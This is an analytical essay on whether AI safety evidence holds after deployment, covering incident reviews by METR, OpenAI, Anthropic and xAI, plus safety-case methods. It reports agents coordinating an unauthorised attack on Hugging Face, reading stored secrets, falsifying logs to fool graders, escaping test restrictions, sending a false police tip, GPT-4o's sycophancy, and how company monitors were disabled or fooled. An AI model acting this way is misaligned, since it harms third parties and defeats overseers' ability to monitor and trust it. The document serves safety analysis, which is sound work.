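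Contact with the message board seems to have strongly influenced whether agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help their "peers". An evaluation that tests each agent alone would have missed this influence.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These elements were not rare individually. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

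METR's limited access restricts what its findings can support. OpenAI chose the period METR reviewed, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. METR could not run the research model that led the attack or search OpenAI's systems itself. Almost all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later, so the public account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

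The agreed scope of METR's work excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The work therefore does not confirm the claim that production guardrails would have detected the incident. OpenAI did, however, invite METR back twice to fill gaps in the data, and it shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. METR, which took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, called the exercise an excellent precedent.

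METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. METR found that the agents often adopted the viewpoint of those they were studying, and in one case left out that a plainly malicious act was deceptive. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have detected it. The investigation therefore shared the weakness of using a model to monitor a related one.

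### Logs that agents can change

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined (about 7%) contained falsified records of what an agent had done. In these, the transcript showed one command, but the agent had arranged for another to run. Every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. The agents tried to fool the automated grader, and METR found no case in which they reasoned about deceiving human investigators. They also left visible traces of the setup and made little effort to disguise their written reasoning.

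OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding. It states that OpenAI saw attempts to manipulate these records, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two organisations published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. One of the two statements is wrong unless OpenAI was referring to other runs or its monitors read a different log from the one METR received.

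The answer matters because logs are the main evidence of whether a protection is operating and what harm has happened. A monitor that relies on a falsified record may approve an action that never took place and miss the one that did. Its measured catch rate could stay high because nobody would know about the actions it missed. Investigators who later read the same log would make the same mistake.

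A log is better evidence if the agent cannot write to the system that produces it. The alert on 19 July came from a security tool that detected unusual account activity, so it did not depend on the agents' own transcripts. But later that day, agents read secrets that included credentials for the tool's sensors, which put this independence at risk.

The copy of the message board that METR studied has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that held the board. METR thought agents were unlikely to have altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

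### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic also had incidents that summer, most of which did not require an agent to escape from anything. In July, it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

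Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 runs and later widened the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. As at OpenAI, they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products.

Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts searched gives a misleadingly low rate. Most of those transcripts probably came from work in which an agent had no chance to attack an outside system, and the number of incidents that the search missed is unknown. Searching old transcripts provides evidence of outcomes, but it did not protect the companies whose systems the models had attacked weeks or months before.

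On 9 October, Anthropic reported a different kind of failure. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

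Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The same disclosure covered models that had exploited flaws on outside servers and others that had bypassed restrictions to reach paid data.

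The tip did little damage because the police department's system marked it as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If a detective had followed the tip in July, an alert in September would have come too late.

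This incident's effects were trivial compared with those of the break-in at Hugging Face, but it exposes a gap that is harder to close. Anthropic meant the model to have internet access, and filling in a form is an ordinary use of a website. The classifier that Anthropic built in August to detect escapes would probably not have flagged the incident, because there was no escape. A protection can therefore run on every task and still not cover a particular kind of harm. A developer has to list the harms it is worried about before it can measure how well its protections cover them.

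Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all of its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Without internet access, an agent cannot send a false tip, even if monitoring would have missed it. However, tests without the internet resemble real work less closely, so they produce weaker evidence. Requiring this confirmation first is sensible because Anthropic will have evidence that monitoring works before it removes the other protection. The requirement would be easier to check if Anthropic said what catch rate counts as reliable.

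### Monitoring inside four companies

Before these incidents, METR had studied how agents are monitored inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

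According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and did both with modest effort.

The researcher had one advantage over a real model, the ability to plan in private. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that the monitors would be very difficult for current models to defeat, because those models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The same monitor could thus be weak or strong depending on whether it covered the planning. OpenAI's later finding that Astra writes down less of its reasoning makes METR's conclusion less secure.

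METR also found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. Consistent with this, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack within about a day of starting to investigate on 19 July. But by then the agents had been using unauthorised message boards for two months, and nobody had started a broad enough investigation. METR's finding is therefore reassuring only if an alert leads somebody to investigate.

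The executive summary of METR's report gives no coverage rates for the four companies, so readers cannot apply the formula to their monitoring. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also let each one redact its private information and, until it had approved what METR could disclose, withdraw without public notice. METR explains that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. These terms probably made the study possible, but they also meant outsiders learned only how well monitoring worked in general, not where it was missing.

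### Extending the coverage

OpenAI's main remedy was to run its monitors in more places. Before July, it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs because it considered them the riskiest. That was reasonable if sandboxed evaluations were as safe as OpenAI believed. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

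If tool-using evaluations took up 2% of a company's computing, monitoring all of them at OpenAI's estimated overhead of roughly 20% would add about 0.4% to the company's total computing bill. So cost is a weak reason to leave evaluations unmonitored, though it is a serious obstacle to monitoring everything a large company runs.

OpenAI's new target of pausing serious cases within about an hour would have been fast enough in July. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several clusters. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. Faster agents would leave less time to respond. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond, and wants the most serious alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

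OpenAI's new rule still excludes evaluations of models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability threshold makes sense for cyberattacks, which take skill, but any model with a web browser can send a false statement to the police. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well below the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the run that sent the tip to Philadelphia.

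## Whether the released system is the one that was tested

Even a protection that runs on every request may perform worse than it did in tests, because the system's configuration and conditions of use can change after testing while the model's weights stay the same.

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. OpenAI measured the effect of one set of instructions, a "confirmation policy" that tells an agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Agents worked through deliberately ambiguous tasks in realistic office software, with and without the policy:

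| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half but GPT-6 Astra's by only about an eighth, so its effect on one model poorly predicted its effect on the next. OpenAI gives its users the policy by default, but a business that builds its own agent on Sol without the policy would probably have a rate closer to the one measured without it.

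Anthropic relied on a system prompt in a similar way when Claude Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt used on its own website and planned to address it through training in later models. A company using Mythos 5 without that prompt would not have the fix.

Other parts of a product can also change without notice. A new tool lets a model take actions that conversation-only tests did not cover. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it sometimes makes a model more flattering. A service can also route requests to different models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the service may switch models for a single message when a conversation turns to a sensitive topic (quoted in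 Willison, 2025).

What users ask can change too. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. A test based on the earlier questions would have become less relevant even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

### GPT-4o's April update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The update changed the model's weights but not its name. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a test of "GPT-4o" could have been run on any of several models.

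OpenAI tested the version it released. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test of the new version with a small group of real users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. It decided to launch because the people who had tried the model liked it.

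The false premise was therefore that the tests predicted how the model would behave in real use. The A/B test was weak evidence for it because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of ratings to its training signals. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well on such a test.

Testing the changes separately did not reveal the problem either. The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

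The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it concluded afterward that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when users' ratings look good.

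### The two-hundredth message

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

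The released system can differ from the one that was tested even if nobody changes the product. Each new message arrives with the earlier ones as part of the model's input, so the two-hundredth message presents a different problem from the first. OpenAI's standard evaluations grade only the final response in a fixed dialogue. A good score on short dialogues does not predict how the model will behave with the people who talk to it longest. OpenAI also found that its filtering classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and it began adjusting their thresholds.

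In October 2025, OpenAI reported results for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations it had built. On a separate set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

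The largest gain was on a new test of conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 27.3% for the August version and 92.6% for the October version. The test did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so nobody could have known the low score at the time.

OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the older version look worse than it was in ordinary use and probably exaggerates the improvement. The October version did slightly worse on two other tests. Its score on extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and its factual error rate on a set of short questions rose from 49% to 52%. These differences may be due to chance, but a developer who retested only the behavior it meant to improve would not have seen them.

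In May 2026, OpenAI described a further update in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). One part was a new safeguard called safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
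|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not give the rates before and after. But the share of safe responses cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by 50%, it must have started at two-thirds or less. So before the update, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. About half a year earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on its other set of long conversations. Both results can be correct, because how often a model fails depends heavily on which difficult conversations the testers choose.

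For Astra, OpenAI used simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Each conversation can develop differently, which makes this a better test of long conversations. OpenAI graded every reply and reported the share that were safe, but that share doesn't show how unsafe replies are spread across conversations. If 99% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. If failures instead cluster in a few conversations, most users would see no unsafe replies, but some would see many.

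### Grok's sixteen hours

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code around the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave a would-be attacker suggestions for breaking into a user's house. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally restored old instructions.

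xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When a post was hateful, these lines led Grok to imitate it. xAI noticed the problem in the morning, but the update had been live for 16 hours by the time it disabled the bot.

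In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Lim also wrote that other services using the same model were unaffected and that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update. If it does, those evaluations either did not include the instructions that ran on X or did not detect their effect. On xAI's account, the false premise was that the released configuration would stay the same.

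In a post quoted by News From The States, Elon Musk said that hours of work on the instructions had not been enough, and blamed "too much garbage" reaching Grok through the underlying model. The two explanations are compatible. The old instructions triggered the posts, but a differently trained model might not have praised Hitler when given the same three lines. A developer can look for this weakness before release by testing a model under many system prompts, including careless ones, as red-teamers already do with users' messages.

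Outsiders had trouble working out which change mattered. On the day of the posts, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on another recent instruction that users were discussing, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction was not among the three lines xAI later blamed.

xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, published the new system prompt and added tests before release. Members of Congress had asked for more detail about such tests. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked which safety evaluations xAI completes before updating Grok, and whether it had followed a different process for an update on 14 May, after which Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial.

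### Same weights, different answers

A released system can also differ from the tested one by accident, because running a model on new hardware or software can change its answers. Three such faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, though Anthropic did not report that they made the answers unsafe.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of input. A wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted some of the text Claude produced. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose the next word. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to strict standards of equivalence, but those standards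 did not prevent the faults.

The routing fault affected only a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the fault as lasting from 5 August to 4 September and worsening from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and that they came to light only after numerous user complaints.

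An average score hides a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally completes 90% of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 70% for 1% of requests. The overall rate falls only to 89.8%. To detect this drop with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to run about 180,000 tasks before the fault and as many after it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 700 tasks before and 700 after would be enough. The developer can't detect the fault at all if it runs its evaluations only on servers without it.

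The same kind of mistake could affect safety. If a router sent 1% of requests to servers with an outdated filter, users of those servers would have weaker protection while the average catch rate barely changed.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, thought this relied too much on evaluations and noted that unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, seemed to be missing. His criticism is a good one for the compiler fault, because checking that two kinds of chip select the same word from the same numbers takes fewer resources and is more precise than running a benchmark of how well Claude writes.

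Anthropic had comparable trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | What testing had found | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, 4 March | Slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks | Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April |
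| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, 26 March | No fault found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful until 10 April |
| A word limit in the system prompt, 16 April | No decline in several weeks of tests | Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April |

With the first change, Anthropic shipped what it had tested but misjudged what users wanted. The second change is closer to a mismatch between the tested and released systems. It introduced a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change in how Anthropic displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions, and a separate internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic responded by asking more of its staff to use exactly the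 version customers have.

The word limit shows how much the detection of a problem can depend on which tests are run. Claude was limited to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

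### When old evidence lapses

If every change to a system invalidated all earlier evidence, developers would have to gather that evidence again even after correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have faced this problem for decades.

US aviation rules treat a change to a certified aircraft design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major. For a significant major change, the manufacturer may have to meet current standards instead of those that applied to the original design. A change can be significant because it invalidates assumptions used in the original certification. The manufacturer can usually keep the older standards for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect.

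For many medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or when the maker substantially changes what the device is for. Makers of AI-enabled devices can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission.

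The aviation rule about assumptions suits AI well because the size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Three lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. For each change, a developer can ask which assumption in its safety argument might now be false. A new tool may create a new way to cause harm and so need a new risk assessment. Moving a model to different chips should barely change its answers, and engineers can check this directly.

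The allowance for unaffected parts fits language models much less well. An engineer can show that a new seat cover does not weaken an aircraft's wing, but a language model processes all its instructions together, so a line about one subject may affect answers on another. For example, a word limit that Anthropic wrote to make Claude less wordy made it worse at programming.

Changes to a system weaken some evidence more than other evidence. A capability evaluation that used many prompts and no filters should still be informative after someone edits the product's system prompt, but a refusal rate measured with the old prompt may not be. New tools could make both results less reliable. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers this kind of change in an appendix of 29 September 2026 on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model is the same, but an always-on agent has more opportunities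 to act unasked than a chatbot that waits for a question.

OpenAI's framework calls for reassessment after a "significant" change and lets the company decide which changes qualify. A plan like the FDA's would make that decision easier to check. The developer would list in advance the changes it may make, the tests for each, and the results that would stop a release. But someone outside the company would need to approve the plan, or a developer under commercial pressure could write it loosely.

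### Retesting at a reasonable cost

Developers can object that they change their products too often to repeat all their safety work each time. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on one filter design. A company that made ten changes a week and repeated that work for each would need more than 400 people working full time. Delaying changes also reduces safety, because some of them fix weaknesses that attackers are already using.

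The objection is right about full retesting, but less demanding methods can catch many of the same problems. Regression tests are fixed tests that a developer reruns after each change to make sure old failures have not returned. OpenAI uses them to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. They take little human effort because a computer can run and grade them. But they cover only problems that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test to rerun in April 2025.

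A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and a change causes a serious failure in one of every 100,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about ten. If the developer has a 20% chance of noticing each failure, it has about an 89% chance of noticing at least one of those ten.

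Staged rollout is a protection as well as a source of evidence, because skipping the small stage would expose many more people to the same fault. It also lets the developer compare users who have the change with users who do not over the same days. Anthropic lacked such a clear comparison in March 2026, when it struggled to distinguish the first complaints about Claude Code from normal variation. It has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (waits before each expansion) for any change that might make Claude less capable.

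Delaying a full release helps only if the developer measures the relevant behavior in the meantime. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was already a small release to real users, and its results were encouraging because it mainly measured user satisfaction. OpenAI then completed the full rollout in about a day, and the model's sycophancy became clear two days later. Keeping the release to 1% of users over the weekend might have spared nearly everyone else, provided that OpenAI was also checking for sycophancy.

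The first users may also differ from those who come later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI might well find problems in how an agent uses office software during the first stage, but it probably would not find problems in how Astra talks to a lonely teenager, however long it waited before expanding access.

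OpenAI's best evidence for staged release comes from a model that can work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. The model got round restrictions in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole course of the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor. It then restored limited access.

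Even when a developer limits who can use an agent, the agent can still affect other people. During one internal evaluation at OpenAI, a model got past a restriction on outside access and posted its results to a public coding site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

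## Keeping a safety argument true after release

When a developer retests its product after every change, somebody still has to decide whether the new evidence supports the old safety argument. In older industries, this work continues for as long as the system exists. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a through-life document, which engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until they take the system out of service.

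They do this because each stage relies on the others. Designers determine which hazards a system will have, testers estimate how serious those hazards are, and operators find out whether the estimates were right. If a part wears out twice as fast as the designers assumed, engineers have to correct the safety argument as well as replace the part.

The AI researchers Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote that British military standards from 1997 required only a single compelling safety case, after which testing could stop. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, because the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing its equipment until it is retired.

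### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over about twenty years, as engineers added ducts and then refuelling equipment to the original design.

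Preparing the safety case should have revealed this danger, but its writers assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They did not properly check their assumptions against the aircraft. They left about 40% of the listed hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it predated the last modifications.

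Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for this kind of failure, in which a safety case has become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believe. Somebody has signed the document, but nobody changes the system because of anything in it.

### Finding no problems at release

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI safety cases are open to a similar failure, in which a developer presents a system as safe because it could not find problems with it at release. AI researchers justify borrowing the method by its record in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. That record supports the method only if researchers also borrow the practices that go with it, and Feakins and colleagues think they have mostly left out the work of assuring safety throughout a system's life. A fuller safety case would also cover decisions made before release, such as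 what to put in the training data or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

The critique is most convincing about development. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, who sorted AI safety arguments into four types, tied their framework to a "deployment window" and deliberately focused on release decisions. People who test AI models have since reached a view similar to the critique's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A safety case about release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of that attack.

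The critique is less fair about what happens after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety cases include continuous monitoring, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. Buhl and colleagues even state when their sketch expires. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) also cover steps taken during development, and ask how far current training rewards deceptive behavior.

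Feakins and colleagues reply that these discussions are thin. They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because dividing the argument can hide how one stage affects another. Yet a company decides whether to start a training run months before it decides whether to release the result, and it needs an argument for each decision. The danger is that nobody carries the assumptions from the first argument to the second. For example, a pretraining case might assume that dangerous biology was removed from the training data, and another team might then fine-tune the model on a large set of virology papers. A shared list of assumptions would address this without combining the arguments into one document.

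Feakins and colleagues offer an example safety case with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for two hazards: a model hiding its real aims, and a model helping with weapons of mass destruction. Its evidence comes from published research rather than from one real system. The example is useful for showing how to lay out a safety case, but it does not show that anyone could complete one for a current model.

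### A safety case for misuse safeguards

One document on Feakins and colleagues' list, Clymer and colleagues' example safety case for safeguards against misuse, deals at length with the period after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped write it, presents it as a way to turn a "patchwork of disconnected evidence" into decisions. In AISI's account, the developer measures how much the safeguards slow attackers, uses that delay to estimate the risk, and keeps monitoring the risk after release.

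The red team supplies the delay. Suppose an attacker would send an unprotected model Q requests a day and needs answers to r of them. That takes r/Q days. With the safeguards on, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting round them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same answers are equally useful either way, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p is the attacker's chance of having succeeded by that time. In this model safeguards reduce risk by making people wait, since some of them will give up first.

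Suppose that 100 novices a year try to build a weapon, and that the safeguards stretch one month's progress to three months and three months' progress to a year. These figures are invented:

| Gives up after | People | Chance of success, unprotected model | Chance of success, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0.01% | About 0 |
| 3 months | 40 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

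The unprotected model would lead to 0.035 expected successes a year and the protected one to 0.009. If 0.002 would be expected without any AI, the protected model adds 0.007. The developer multiplies this increase by the expected damage from one success and compares the result with its limit.

Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed, so the result can look much more exact than it is. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend pessimistic estimates. They also warn that overly pessimistic estimates will "cry wolf".

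Three policies then govern what the developer does:

- It does not release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the limit.
- It keeps the red team working after release. Red-teamers may spend months on an attack, search the internet for methods and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as real attackers could.
- If the estimate is heading past the limit, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

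Clymer and colleagues tested whether reacting within a month is fast enough by simulating a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to use the model's answers. A developer that reacts within a month would therefore have two months to spare.

The red-team results, the risk estimate and the signal after release are evidence, while the filters, account bans, daily repairs and restriction of access are the protection. The second and third policies connect the evidence to the protection, but that connection fails if the developer responds slowly. The developer may then learn more every day about how dangerous its product has become without making anyone who uses it or is affected by it safer.

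The time taken to notice a problem counts too. If nobody discovers the jailbreak for ten weeks and the developer then takes its full month to repair it, the risk will pass the limit more than a week before the repair. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues include the time taken to notice the problem in the month, but their safety case starts the month when the developer identifies the risk. A developer that adopts the policy should specify when the month starts.

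The method doesn't work for fast harms, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day. If an attacker could get that help from a jailbroken product, a response within a month would come after the damage, so the safety case would have to depend on protections that act immediately.

Other assumptions have also become less plausible since 2025. The example dismisses rare misaligned behavior partly because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself, but this is much harder to claim about a model rated Critical for cybersecurity. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people try, but news of an easy method could well attract more people.

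Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that within the previous year it had successfully tested rapidly reverting to an earlier model and rapidly tightening safeguards, including for models used internally. Such drills are good evidence that the controls work, but weaker evidence that people will use them. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff let a cybersecurity evaluation continue after the alert.

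### Dynamic safety cases

Updating a safety argument by hand takes time, and people put it off. *I came, I saw, I certified*, a 2024 review of safety assurance for software-controlled machines, warns that an ordinary assurance case can become incorrect or obsolete while the system is operating. Engineers connect a dynamic safety case to live measurements, so that a change in the data prompts a change in the argument. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli coined the term, and Habli is also one of the three critics of AI safety cases. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the central idea as connecting safety monitoring to specific changes to the argument.

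Engineers check whether a safety argument still holds after release by using safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) discusses their use for autonomous vehicles, where a safety case starts from the "world as imagined" and operation reveals the "world as observed". *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI. It proposes software that partly automates revisions to the safety case, and demonstrates the software on a safety case about cyberattacks.

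Suppose a safety case claims that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests. Every day the developer sends 1,000 known harmful requests through the live filter and counts the misses. It expects about 50 and sets the threshold at 70. If the claim is true, the count will exceed 70 by chance less than once a year. If an engineer accidentally doubles the miss rate, the count will almost certainly exceed 70 the same day. The software then marks the claim as unsupported and alerts the person responsible for it.

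A fixed set of test requests is a good way to catch faults like the ones that degraded Claude in 2025, provided that the requests reach every group of servers. It will not catch a new jailbreak, as with other fixed tests, so a developer would need a second indicator, such as the share of its red team's harmful requests that the system answered that week.

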